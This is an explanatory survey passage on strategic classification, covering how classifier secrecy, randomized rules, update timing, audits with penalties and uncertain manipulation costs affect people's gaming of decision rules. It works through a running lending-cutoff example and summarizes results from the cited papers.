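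A lender might instead test a new rule at one branch before using it everywhere. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what such a test can show when the people in the sample, the wider population, or both react to the predictions. Their analysis assumes only that reactions change gradually with the model, and it doesn't require knowing anyone's costs. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while everyone else does the opposite, so the model looks accurate in the test but fails when the lender uses it everywhere.

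Their bounds on the gap between the two error rates grow with the strength of the reaction. They illustrate this with German records of job seekers, where officials might use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training. As officials send more people to training based on the predictions, the model changes the population more, and the sample becomes less informative about how well the model will predict.

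## Secrecy, randomness and the speed of adaptation

So far we have assumed that the lender announces its cutoff and each applicant responds to it once. Many real decision makers hide their rules, and some of the people they judge, such as spammers, come back repeatedly. The lender's best cutoff can stop working if either assumption fails.

### The case against secrecy

Companies often say they keep classifiers secret to prevent gaming, most notably in credit scoring. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information about a classifier can leak and outsiders can often work out its behaviour from its decisions. Regulations also sometimes require openness. Hardt and colleagues accept, however, that for some problems a classifier may perform well only if it stays secret.

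Their view resembles the principle behind white-box threat models, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. Only a cipher's key has to stay secret, and an army can replace a stolen key much more easily than a whole system. A hidden cutoff makes a poor key, because the lender uses the same one for thousands of applicants and every decision reveals something about it.

When agents are strategic, a rule that works well in public can work less well in secret. Kerckhoffs's principle warns against relying on secrecy, but it doesn't imply that secrecy does harm.

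### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a lender that keeps its classifier f secret. Each applicant sees the features of m other people, such as friends, along with the decisions they received, and fits a classifier f̂ to these examples. The applicant then best-responds to f̂. The lender has designed f to withstand gaming, but on the assumption that people respond to f itself. If err(f, g) is the error rate of f when people best-respond to g, the price of opacity is

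err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

In the lending example, suppose the lender hides its cutoff of 8 and applicants guess slightly wrong:

| Cutoff that applicants believe in | Who gets a loan | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | everyone who starts at 8 or above | 20% |
| 8 | everyone who starts above 6 | 0% |
| 8.1 | everyone who starts above 6.1 | 1% |

Applicants who believe the cutoff is 7.9 buy only enough points to reach 7.9, so the lender, whose actual cutoff is 8, rejects everyone who needed to buy points. The applicants were wrong about only 1% of scores, those between 7.9 and 8, but the lender now wrongly rejects 20% of all applicants.

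Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose classification depends on whether they respond to f or to f̂ the "enlargement set". In the first row, it is everyone who starts between 6 and 8. Everyone in this set is accepted if they know the rule and rejected if they have to guess. The reverse can't happen, because anyone who can reach an accepted score would do so if they knew the rule.

The qualified people in the set are new mistakes, while the unqualified ones are old mistakes that secrecy corrects. Secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the public rule makes, so

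price of opacity ≥ share of people in the enlargement set − 2 × err(f, f).

Hiding the rule is therefore certain to hurt if the set contains more than twice as many people as the public rule misclassifies.

Secrecy can also help a lender whose rule ignores gaming. With a cutoff of 6, such a lender has an error rate of 20% if applicants know the rule. If they all think the cutoff is 5.9, everyone who buys points falls short and the lender makes no mistakes. If they all think it is 6.1, the error rate is 19%. But this lender also has the most to lose if the rule leaks.

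Ghalme and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with one normally distributed feature, where people above the average were qualified. Under their cost function, about 48% of people were qualified but had to change their feature to reach the right cutoff. The price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when each person saw only a few examples. It levelled off at about 30 points once they saw 100 or so, even though their guesses were by then close to the true rule.

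They then used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American platform for loans between individuals. An ordinary classifier got 84% right on unaltered data, and Algorithm 1 of Hardt and colleagues was about as accurate when simulated users knew the rule. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 points when users saw few examples, and still by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. Many users changed their features in the right direction, but not far enough.

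Prosper's data also record social connections, so the researchers could simulate users who learned from their neighbours. One user's original application would have succeeded, but nearly all her neighbours had failed to get loans. She concluded that she had to change her application, and was then rejected because of the change. A secret rule can therefore put people with few or unrepresentative contacts at a disadvantage.

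The labels in this experiment were Prosper's own risk ratings, not records of repayment, and the users' responses were simulated. People who aimed slightly above their estimate of the cutoff would avoid much of the loss, as the last row of the table shows. But better guesses don't remove the problem in the lending example, because a whole group of people aims at the same point and a tiny error can leave all of them on the wrong side of the cutoff.

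The lender could avoid the problem if it knew how applicants form their beliefs. For example, if it knew that they always guess 0.1 too low, it could set the cutoff at 6 and make no mistakes. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the usual learning guarantees carry over to a lender with this knowledge, but a real lender that hides its rule will rarely know this.

### People who know only the old rules

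Applicants sometimes know past rules but not the current one, for example when universities publish last year's admission cutoffs. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who respond to a weighted average of past classifiers. Each step back in time multiplies a classifier's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. When γ is near 0, people respond almost only to the most recent past classifier, and when it is near 1, they give all past classifiers similar weight.

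When a learner doesn't randomise, decides on one person at a time, and has a perfect rule in its class, hiding each classifier instead of announcing it can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. This is because people may go on responding to the old rules for some time after the learner corrects them.

In other cases the multiplier is the largest number of original records that people could turn into the same record. Under a hidden rule, the learner can no longer assume that a rejected record is unaltered, because people who respond to outdated rules may change their records and still be rejected. The learner can't tell what their original records were.

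These are worst-case results about the mistakes that come from learning in secret. A learner who had the perfect rule from the start and never changed it would make no mistakes in either setting.

### Hiding only the draw

A lender can also publish its rule but leave part of the decision to chance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies classifiers that accept each record with some probability. In an example with a single feature, half the population has record 1 and is unqualified, and the other half has record 2 and is qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and moving from record 1 to record 2 costs 0.5.

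Any rule without randomness ends up accepting everyone or no one, so it is right half the time. A random rule can instead always accept record 2 and accept record 1 with probability one half. Moving from record 1 to record 2 would then raise a person's chance of acceptance by one half. The value of that gain equals the cost of moving, so nobody moves. The rule is right about everyone at record 2 and half the people at record 1, so its accuracy is 75%.

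In the lending example, the lender could let the chance of a loan rise steadily from 0 at a score of 5 to 1 at a score of 7. Each extra point then adds one half to the chance of a loan worth 2, so it is worth 1. A point also costs 1, so nobody has a reason to buy any.

| Published rule | Error | Average spending by qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 7 | 10% | 0.125 |
| Cutoff of 8 | 0% | 0.5 |
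| Chance rising from 0 at 5 to 1 at 7 | 5% | 0 |

The lottery does better than the cutoff of 7 on both measures. It is also manipulation-proof in Zhang and Conitzer's strict sense. The best rule without randomness that met this standard rejected everyone and had an error rate of 40%.

Braverman and Garg define a classifier's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend, in units where acceptance is worth 1. This gives 0.9 for the cutoff of 8 and 0.95 for the lottery. They prove that, under certain conditions on costs, some rule that gives nobody a reason to move always has the highest possible efficiency. The proof takes any rule f and gives each person, without moving, the chance

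g(x) = max over y of [ f(y) − c(x, y) ],

which is what they could have secured under f after subtracting the cost of moving. Qualified people lose no more in chances than they save in costs, and no unqualified person's chance goes up.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, find that the best randomised classifier is sometimes more accurate than the best deterministic one, and never less accurate. It is never less accurate because a deterministic classifier is a randomised one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.

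The lottery works only if applicants can't see the result of the draw before they act. It is equivalent to drawing a cutoff at random between 5 and 7. If the lender announced each cutoff as it was drawn, applicants would respond to it and the average error would be 20%. The advice is the opposite for a learner still looking for a good rule, as in the work of Hutton and colleagues. Braverman and Garg's lender already knows people's costs and uses the lottery to remove the incentive to move.

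Keeping the promise to randomise is harder. Once nobody games the rule, every score is genuine, and the lender would make no mistakes if it secretly applied a cutoff of 6. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a lottery is more accurate than every fixed rule, the decision maker has an incentive to abandon it. The law may also require a lender to treat identical applicants the same way.

Their alternative is to make the features noisy. Suppose the lender sees each score with a random error, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and accepts anyone whose observed score is at least 6. An applicant's chance of a loan again rises from 0 at a true score of 5 to 1 at 7, so nobody buys points. The lender gets the benefit of the lottery without having to promise to keep the rule, because it has no reason to change it. An applicant with an observed score of exactly 6 is as likely to be qualified as not.

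Noise can also help when groups face different costs of changing their features. In one of Braverman and Garg's examples, two groups are equally qualified, but the best single cutoff is less accurate for the smaller group whether its costs are higher or lower. With enough noise, nobody changes their feature, and accuracy is the same for both groups. Braverman and Garg suggest that regulators may find it easier to limit the information an institution receives than to make it ignore information it has. But their examples use noise of exactly the right size, and too much would make the feature useless.

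### The faster side follows

Announcing a rule makes the lender the leader only if the rule stays in place long enough for people to respond. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of moves depends on who updates more often. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers tune their messages to it, and the email provider is the leader. If the provider retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, a spammer's income depends mostly on how the retrained filter treats the new messages. He should anticipate the retraining when he writes them, which makes him the leader.

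Ride-hailing drivers have used this kind of power. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then log back on.

"Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?" proves that, under some technical conditions, a decision maker who updates slowly approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads, and one who updates quickly approaches the equilibrium in which the agents lead. Both sides may prefer the second. In a simple version of the paper's regression example, one feature x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is x plus noise. The model predicts θx, and everyone can freely raise x by up to 2 to get a higher prediction. If everyone adds μ, the best θ is 1/(1 + μ²), and people's predictions rise by μ/(1 + μ²).

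| Leader | Amount people add | Weight θ | Average rise in prediction | Model's loss beyond the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision maker | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| People | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the decision maker leads, people add as much as they can to the feature, so the decision maker gives it little weight. When people lead, they add less than they could, because adding more would make the retrained model rely less on the feature. If people can add at most 1, the order makes no difference.

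For logistic regression in which only agents with negative labels move, Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the agents lead. In simulations, both sides did better when the agents led, provided that agents could move by 2 and at most half of them had positive labels. The advantage disappeared when agents could move by only 1 or when 90% had positive labels.

In the regression example, the order matters only because the model can't add a constant to its predictions. If it could, it would subtract the shift. The theory also treats the whole population as one player, but a single borrower can't noticeably change how a lender retrains, so he has no reason to hold back unless many others do too.

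In the lending example, the lender prefers to lead because a cutoff of 8 gives it no errors. If applicants led, those who start between 5 and 6 could each buy one point. The lender would then see equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people at every score from 6 to 7, and no rule could bring its error below 10%.

### Agents who mislead the learner

An agent who expects to return may also accept a loss now to mislead the learner. A spammer, for example, could let a filter catch messages that he knows how to disguise. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies such agents, who value a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now. The best-responding agents of the basic game are the short-sighted case, γ = 0.

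Their remedy is to wait. Suppose payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1, and nothing the agent does affects the learner's choices until D rounds later. The most that misleading the learner can earn is then

γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ/(1 − γ).

A rational agent gives up no more than this limit today. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 44 rounds brings the limit below 0.1, so the agent behaves almost as if it were short-sighted. With γ = 0.99, it takes a delay of 688 rounds to do the same.

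The learner still has to tolerate small deviations. In one application, Haghtalab and colleagues consider a seller who doesn't know how much a returning buyer values a good. Suppose the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller, who knows only that it lies between 0 and 1, tries a price of 0.5. Refusing would cost the buyer 0.3 today but might bring lower prices for years.

The seller therefore waits to use the buyer's answer until misleading her could earn the buyer at most 0.25, which takes about 37 rounds if γ is 0.9. While she waits, she charges a price she expects the buyer to accept. She then allows for an error of 0.25, so she concludes from a refusal only that the value is below 0.75, and from a purchase only that it is above 0.25.

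For strategic classification, they combine delay with Dong and colleagues' method of small random changes, and the regret bound grows only slowly with the agent's patience. These models leave out a drawback of delay. If spammers invent a new trick, a filter that ignores the last 44 rounds will let it through for 44 rounds.

### Publishing and updating a defence

A defender whose rule already accounts for gaming has good reason to publish it, since people who know the rule respond as the defender expected. Secrecy makes more sense for a rule that doesn't account for gaming, but only until people learn the rule. A defender who randomises to deter gaming can publish the probabilities and keep only the result of the draw secret.

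How often to update a model depends on what the opponent wants. A lender with a good estimate of applicants' costs should choose a cutoff that accounts for how they will respond and keep it in place long enough for them to learn it. Frequent refitting gives up the advantage of moving first and, as the retraining examples showed, can leave the lender stuck at a worse cutoff. If a few large or coordinated opponents are trying to steer the model, updating it in delayed batches gives them less reason to.

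The advice reverses when the opponent's goals are exactly opposed to the defender's. Zrnic and colleagues point out that following is never worse than leading in a zero-sum game, so the defender should react as fast as it can. This helps only if the defender adapts faster than the attacker. For example, an email provider that retrains every day is still the leader against a spammer who rewrites his messages every hour.

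## Detection and penalties as part of the attacker's cost

So far the lender has responded to gaming by changing how it decides, for example by raising the cutoff or leaving close cases to chance. It could instead keep the cutoff at 6 and make buying points riskier by investigating some of the people it is about to approve, then refusing and fining anyone who bought their way past the cutoff. Applicants who start at 6 or above don't need to buy points, so accurate audits would not penalize them.

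### How much checking is enough

Let g be the gain from acceptance, p the probability that the lender detects a manipulation, and F the penalty, in the same units as g. Detection also cancels the gain, because the applicant doesn't get the loan. A manipulation then earns g with probability 1 − p and loses F with probability p. Leaving aside what the manipulation itself costs, its expected payoff is

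(1 − p)g − pF = g − p(g + F).

This is zero or less exactly when

p ≥ g / (g + F).

At or above that level, manipulation doesn't pay even for someone who can do it for free. In the lending example g is 2, and 40% of applicants are qualified:

| Penalty F | Share of approved applicants the lender must audit | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 25% | 10% |
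| 18 | 10% | 4% |

Under each of these policies no unqualified applicant buys points, so a cutoff of 6 makes no errors and qualified applicants pay nothing. The cutoff of 8 also made no errors, but it had a social burden of 0.5. With audits, the lender pays to tell applicants apart, rather than the qualified applicants.

The lender can audit fewer people if it also takes the price of points into account. An unqualified applicant who presents a score of s has paid at least s − 6 for it, so an audit rate of (8 − s)/(2 + F) is enough to deter them. No unqualified applicant will pay for a score of 8 or more, so those scores need no audits. With a penalty of F = 2, the audit rate falls from one half at a score of 6 to one quarter at 7 and zero at 8. The lender then audits 5% of all applicants instead of 20%.

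This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what they could get by spending their time and money on something else. Under this assumption, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits. Becker also asks how many offences a society should tolerate, since catching offenders costs money.

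He reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of conviction affects crime more than the severity of punishment does, and remarks that no prominent theory explained it. The formula above gives one possible reason. Raising p by 10% raises the expected loss p(g + F) by 10%, but raising F by 10% raises it by less because the lost gain g stays the same. With g and F both equal to 2, the increase is 5%.

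### Auditing what people report

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) applies the idea to agencies that allocate resources such as housing for homeless people. An agency knows some facts about each applicant from government records and relies on the applicant for others, such as a history of drug use. It publishes a scoring rule and helps everyone whose score reaches a threshold. Applicants can report anything at no cost, but the agency can audit up to B of them. An audited applicant who lied loses the help, which is worth 1, and pays a fine c.

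The expected gain from a successful lie is 1 − (1 + c) × (probability of an audit). Nobody gains by lying if the probability of an audit is at least 1/(1 + c), which is the condition above with g = 1 and F = c. If the agency can't audit anyone, a fixed scoring rule removes the incentive to lie only if it ignores everything people report about themselves.

Under a threshold, the agency's best policy is to audit every suspicious report with equal probability. A report is suspicious if it earns help and could have come from someone who doesn't qualify. Because lying is free, liars will choose the lie the agency audits least, so the agency should shift audits towards that lie until all lies are equally risky. It should not waste audits on reports that its own records already confirm. The lender's audits could vary with the score only because larger manipulations cost its applicants more. Estornell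 and colleagues leave such costs for future work.

Their guarantee covers one person who considers lying while everyone else tells the truth, which matters when the number of audits is fixed. Suppose 100 people apply, the agency can audit ten, and 39 honest applicants make suspicious reports. A single liar is one of 40 suspicious applicants, so the chance of an audit is one in four, and a fine of 3 is just enough to deter the lie. But if all 61 remaining applicants lie, the chance falls to one in ten, and each liar expects to gain 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. Honesty and mass lying can therefore both persist under the same rules. An agency that commits to a fixed audit rate avoids this, but may have to pay for far more audits than it expected.

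When k places go to the applicants with the highest scores, finding the best audit policy is NP-hard even with four applicants. But if the agency audits B of the k winners at random and fines liars c, nobody gains by lying as long as (1 + c)B/k is at least 1. For example, ten audits and a fine of 3 are enough for 40 places, however many people lie, because the number of winners is fixed.

Computing exactly how much incentive to lie remains can be intractable even with two applicants, although random sampling often gives a good estimate. All of these results are proofs, with no experiments on real applicants. A follow-up paper by Estornell, Chen and colleagues, *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, distinguishes lying from genuine improvement, which an agency may want to encourage.

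### Choosing which claims to check

The classifier and the audits also affect each other, because giving a feature more weight increases the reward for faking it. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) let a firm jointly choose a linear classifier, a probability of detection for each feature that people can fake, and the penalty. A person compares the total cost of each fake, which is its direct cost plus p(g + F), with the cost of qualifying honestly.

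In the paper's example, the gain from acceptance, g, is 1 and the penalty for being caught, F, is 1, so g + F is 2. A rejected applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate their income at a cost of 0.3 or invent assets at a cost of 0.2.

| Audit rate on both claims | Price of earning the credential | Price of faking income | Price of faking assets | What the applicant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
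| 0% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | fakes assets |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | fakes assets |
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | earns the credential |

Faking assets saves an applicant 0.4 compared with earning the credential, so auditing 20% of asset claims, rather than 40%, is enough to remove the advantage. For income, 15% is enough. Deterring an applicant with no honest way to qualify would take a higher rate, because their alternative to faking is rejection. Auditing 40% of asset claims would deter that applicant from faking assets but would not make the applicant qualified.

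Audits are most valuable when the lender can't raise the cutoff any further. Suppose only applicants who start at 9 or above are qualified. The lender would need a cutoff of 11 to allow for a reach of 2, but scores stop at 10. With a cutoff of 10, the lender accepts everyone who starts above 8 and gets 10% of decisions wrong, the same as if it rejected everybody. With enough audits, it can set the cutoff at 9 and make no errors. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove more generally that a feature worthless to a firm without audits can recover its full predictive value if audits are free and accurate.

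Allocating audits can be hard when people have several ways to cheat. If one applicant can fake either income or assets and another can fake either assets or job history, auditing assets alone stops neither of them. To deter a person, the firm has to cover every option that person has. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best allocation is NP-hard when the firm has a fixed inspection budget and many features to check. An efficient method exists if the firm instead pays for each inspection, with no fixed limit, and counts only the people it deters.

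The model assumes that the firm announces its audit rate and keeps to it. Applicants respond to the rate they believe, so a hidden rate of 20% deters no more faking than an announced rate of 5% if applicants believe it is 5%. A firm may be tempted to stop auditing once it no longer finds any fakes, even though it finds none because the audits deter them.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti illustrate the theory with simulated populations that respond as the model predicts. The simulations show how the parts of the model interact, but they provide no evidence about how real applicants respond to audits. The Kenyan experiment of Björkegren and colleagues doesn't provide that evidence either, since nobody in it faced an audit.

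### Covert adversaries in cryptography

Cryptographers reached a similar idea while studying secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result from their private data without revealing the data to each other. Two hospitals might count the patients they have in common without exchanging patient lists. Traditional theory has two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious adversary may deviate from the protocol in any way. Protocols that withstand malicious adversaries need much more computation and communication.

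*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) adds a third kind of adversary to the usual semi-honest and malicious ones. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught, like a company or institution that can't risk the damage to its reputation. The definition uses a deterrence factor ε between 0 and 1. If an adversary's strategy would let it cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least εp. The required detection rate depends on p because an adversary that cheats in only 1% of runs can't be caught in half of them.

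Any protocol that is secure against malicious adversaries is also secure against covert ones for every ε, and security against covert adversaries implies security against semi-honest ones unless ε is vanishingly small.

What it makes cheaper is the checking. In Andrew Yao's classic two-party protocol, one party encrypts a circuit that computes the result and the other runs it. The first party could cheat by sending a circuit that computes something else. Aumann and Lindell have it send ℓ circuits, of which the other party opens all but one, chosen at random, and checks them. One bad circuit goes unnoticed only if it is the one left closed, which happens with probability 1/ℓ. A second safeguard splits each input bit into m random shares. Together they give

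ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)).

When ℓ and m are both 3, ε is one half, and when both are 10, it is about 0.9. Aumann and Lindell compare the workload at these settings with that of a leading protocol of the time for malicious adversaries. That protocol's workload grew with a security parameter that had to be at least 680, although researchers conjectured that 160 would be enough.

Their theorem guarantees detection, but whether detection deters anyone depends on the stakes, as it does for the lender. If detection also cancels the gain, ε = ½ is enough to deter an attacker when the penalty is at least as large as the gain, and ε = 0.9 is enough when the penalty is at least a ninth of it.

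Detection doesn't always cancel the gain. In Aumann and Lindell's weaker definitions, a party that gets caught may already have learned the others' secrets. In the strongest one, it learns nothing. They compare this to a bank robber, who has less to fear if he can keep the money after his arrest. If the gain survives detection, the condition becomes

p ≥ g / F,

because the cheat always receives g. A lender that pays out the loan first, and can't recover it after an audit, would have to audit every approved applicant with a penalty of 2, and one in nine with a penalty of 18. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, no amount of auditing will be enough.

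The penalty also has to be enforceable. In the basic covert model, an honest party that detects cheating can't prove it to anyone else, such as a judge. According to *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015), this prevents people from using covert protocols in many practical settings. *Calling Out Cheaters* presents a protocol that gives the honest party a certificate of cheating to publish, which dishonest parties can't forge to frame somebody innocent. It argues that fear of public humiliation or legal action makes even a small ε enough to deter cheating.

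### When auditors accuse honest people

Real audits are sometimes wrong. Suppose the lender audits every approved applicant with the same probability, and 5% of its audits of honest applicants wrongly find manipulation.

| Penalty | Audit rate | Qualified applicants wrongly accused | Loss to each | Average loss per qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.5% | 4 | 0.1 |
| 18 | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 0.1 |

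The average loss is the same in both rows. It equals the audit's error rate times g, because the lender sets p(g + F) equal to g. It is well below the 0.5 that qualified applicants spend on average under a cutoff of 8, and would reach 0.5 only if audits were wrong 25% of the time. But under the larger penalty, a fifth as many people each lose five times as much.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that firms and society prefer different combinations of penalty and audit rate. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations chooses the largest penalty the law allows, since that saves on audits and leads to fewer wrongful rejections. If the harm to an accused person grows faster than the penalty, society does better with a smaller penalty and more audits. Under mild conditions, accuracy in their basic model is highest at the audit rate that just deters gaming. Audits beyond that rate only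 add false accusations, since nobody is left to deter. In one simulation, in which honest people differed in their exposure to false accusations, the firm preferred an audit rate of about 0.80, while the best rate for society was about 0.75.

### Opponents with little to lose

A penalty deters only people who have something to lose. If an attacker can abandon an account and open another, the penalty is only the price of a new account. Suppose a spammer earns 10 cents from each message that gets through and loses an account worth 1 cent whenever the filter catches him. The provider would have to catch 10 messages in 11 to make spamming unprofitable. At a detection rate of 90%, he loses nine accounts for each message that gets through and still makes a cent. Aumann and Lindell's protocols identify the party that cheated, but this deters only parties that value their reputation.

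Fines also fail against people who can't pay them or who live where no court can reach them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that when people differ in how much they would lose, a uniform audit rate deters those with the most at stake first, and the firm's best policy may be to tolerate the rest. The undeterred are therefore likely to include professional fraudsters using stolen identities. Applicants with very large gains are also hard to deter. If the lender audits one claim in ten, a penalty of 18 stops an applicant with a gain of 2, but deterring one with a gain of 162 would take audits of nine in ten.

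### Audits that people can fool

Audits that miss some manipulations must be more frequent to deter the same people. If they miss a share m, the lender needs an audit rate of at least g/((g + F)(1 − m)). With a penalty of 2, audits that miss more than half of all manipulations can't deter everyone, even if the lender audits every approved applicant. With a penalty of 18, audits that miss 80% can still deter everyone if the lender audits half of approved applicants. Severe penalties can compensate for poor audits, but poor audits may also accuse more honest people.

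People may also learn how to avoid detection. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's main results assume that the chance of detection depends on which features someone fakes, not on how much they change them. If small fakes are harder to spot, a person may do better by changing several features slightly. In their simulations, audits lost their value only when even large fakes escaped detection. But a lender that automates its audits has in effect built a second classifier, which applicants can also learn to game.

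## Whether real attackers have bounded costs and gains

A defender who plans for attackers with limited incentives and budgets can ignore any change that would cost an attacker more than it earns. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The defender can estimate what changes cost and what success is worth.
2. Attackers choose the response that leaves them the largest gain after costs.
3. Each attacker pays for each attack.
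4. An attack can earn only a limited amount.
5. Costs hold steady while the defence is in use.

Even the lender's cutoff of 8 depends on all five premises, because it assumes that no applicant will pay for more than 2 points. None of the premises is exactly true of real opponents, but some failures do much more damage than others, and a defender can sometimes make up for them.

### Estimating what changes cost

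Suppose the lender keeps its cutoff at 8 but has misjudged by one point how far applicants will raise their scores. If they will raise them by up to 3 points, everyone who starts above 5 gets a loan, including the unqualified applicants between 5 and 6. If they will raise them by only 1 point, the lender rejects everyone who starts below 7, including the qualified applicants between 6 and 7. The error rate is 10% in both cases.

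The damage is modest because scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, which puts few applicants close to the line between qualified and unqualified. If instead half of the applicants started at 5.95 and half at 6.05, a cutoff of 8 would still sort them perfectly with a reach of exactly 2. With a reach of 2.1 everyone would get in, and with a reach of 1.9 nobody would, so a 5% mistake about the reach would raise the error rate from 0% to 50%.

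Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that any mistake about the relative costs of changing different features can make a classifier wrong about half of the people. They study linear classifiers and costs that grow with the distance moved, where each feature can have its own cost per unit of change. For any two different sets of these costs, they construct a population that can be classified perfectly under either set, but any classifier that is perfect under one set gets half of the people wrong under the other.

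That population is built to exploit the mistake, so the theorem doesn't show what happens in a typical one. They also calculate the damage in a more ordinary case, with two equally large groups whose features follow normal distributions. A wrong cost estimate in effect moves the classifier's boundary towards one of the groups. If each group's centre is two standard deviations from the correct boundary, a shift of half a standard deviation adds 1.4 percentage points to the error rate, a shift of one adds 5.7 points, and a shift of two adds 22.7.

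Errors in the estimated cost per point matter most for features that cost little to change, because reach is the gain divided by that cost. With a gain of 2, if a point costs 1 and the lender estimates 1.1, it expects a reach of about 1.8 instead of 2. If a point costs 0.1 and the lender estimates 0.2, the error is still 0.1, but the lender expects a reach of 10 instead of 20.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that a lender that deliberately assumes changes are easy for applicants may set its cutoff too high for some qualified applicants to reach, so this assumption doesn't solve the problem.

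Their alternative is minimax learning over a set of costs. The defender lists all the cost functions that seem plausible and looks for the classifier that does best under whichever of them is worst for it:

min over classifiers of max over plausible costs c of loss(classifier, c).

Suppose the lender thinks a point costs about 1 but could cost anywhere from 0.5 to 2. The reach could then be anywhere from 4 points at the lowest cost to 1 point at the highest.

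| Cutoff | Error if a point costs 0.5 | Error if it costs 1 | Error if it costs 2 | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 8.5 | 15% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| 10 | 0% | 20% | 30% | 30% |

The minimax cutoff is 8.5. Compared with a cutoff of 8, it reduces the worst error from 20% to 15%, but if the lender's best guess was right, it needlessly makes 5% of decisions wrong. A longer list of plausible costs increases this needless error, so the list should be no longer than necessary.

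Searching through every plausible set of costs looks impractical when there are many features. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld avoid the search by showing that, for a given classifier, a cost function affects the loss they use only through one number, the most a person can raise their weighted score without spending more than they gain. Suppose a classifier gives weights of 3 and 4 to two features, and the cost of a change is the straight-line distance moved. Someone with a gain of 1 can raise their score by at most 5. If changing the second feature costs half as much, they can raise it by about 8.5.

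Their method therefore looks for the most damaging value of this number within the plausible range, adjusts the classifier slightly to reduce the loss at that value, and repeats. A penalty on the same number keeps the objective convex, so the search can't get stuck at a poor solution. The method is efficient, but its guarantee applies to a training loss that overstates the error rate, so the resulting classifier may not have the lowest worst-case error rate.

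The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, since a defender who can't determine exact costs can work with a range. The defender still has to estimate that range, and few could run an experiment like the one in Kenya. A defender could also try several rules in turn and watch how people respond, but Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld note that this may be infeasible in financial regulation, and unethical or too harmful in some other settings.

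### How people and attackers actually respond

In the basic model, strategic agents compute their best response exactly. To see how close people come, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, gave 100 Americans a puzzle. In the puzzle, each participant had ten hours to spend improving a relative's college application, which an AI system would judge by a weighted sum of scores. A bar chart showed the true weights. Each of the first four hours spent on an item added 5 points to its score, each of the next four added 2.5, and each further hour added 1.

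Some participants had only a résumé and a cover letter to improve, and others also had an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The weights were either similar or clearly unequal.

| Version of the puzzle | Found a best answer | Put all ten hours into one item | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two items, similar weights | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four items, similar weights | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two items, unequal weights | 5 | 3 | 16 |
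| Four items, unequal weights | 1 | 1 | 22 |

Most people did well when the weights were similar, because spreading out their hours was then a good strategy. When the weights were unequal, they still spread their hours too widely. With two items, the best plan was eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter, but people gave the résumé about two hours too few on average. With four items, they gave the most important one about four hours too few, and 18 of the 24 spent time on the LinkedIn profile, which was always a waste.

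This is decent evidence that people misjudge even a simple rule they can see in full. It is weaker evidence about loan applicants or fraudsters, who have much more at stake than participants in a five-and-a-half-minute survey and can try more than once.

Ebrahimi and colleagues model the mistake as a best response to the wrong weights. Someone who thinks the rule is easier than it is may fall short or not try, while someone who thinks it is harder may overshoot or give up. The firm benefits from these mistakes if the people who fall short are mostly unqualified, but loses if they are mostly qualified. Even a firm that accounts for people's misperceptions when choosing its rule can do worse than it would against people who respond perfectly.

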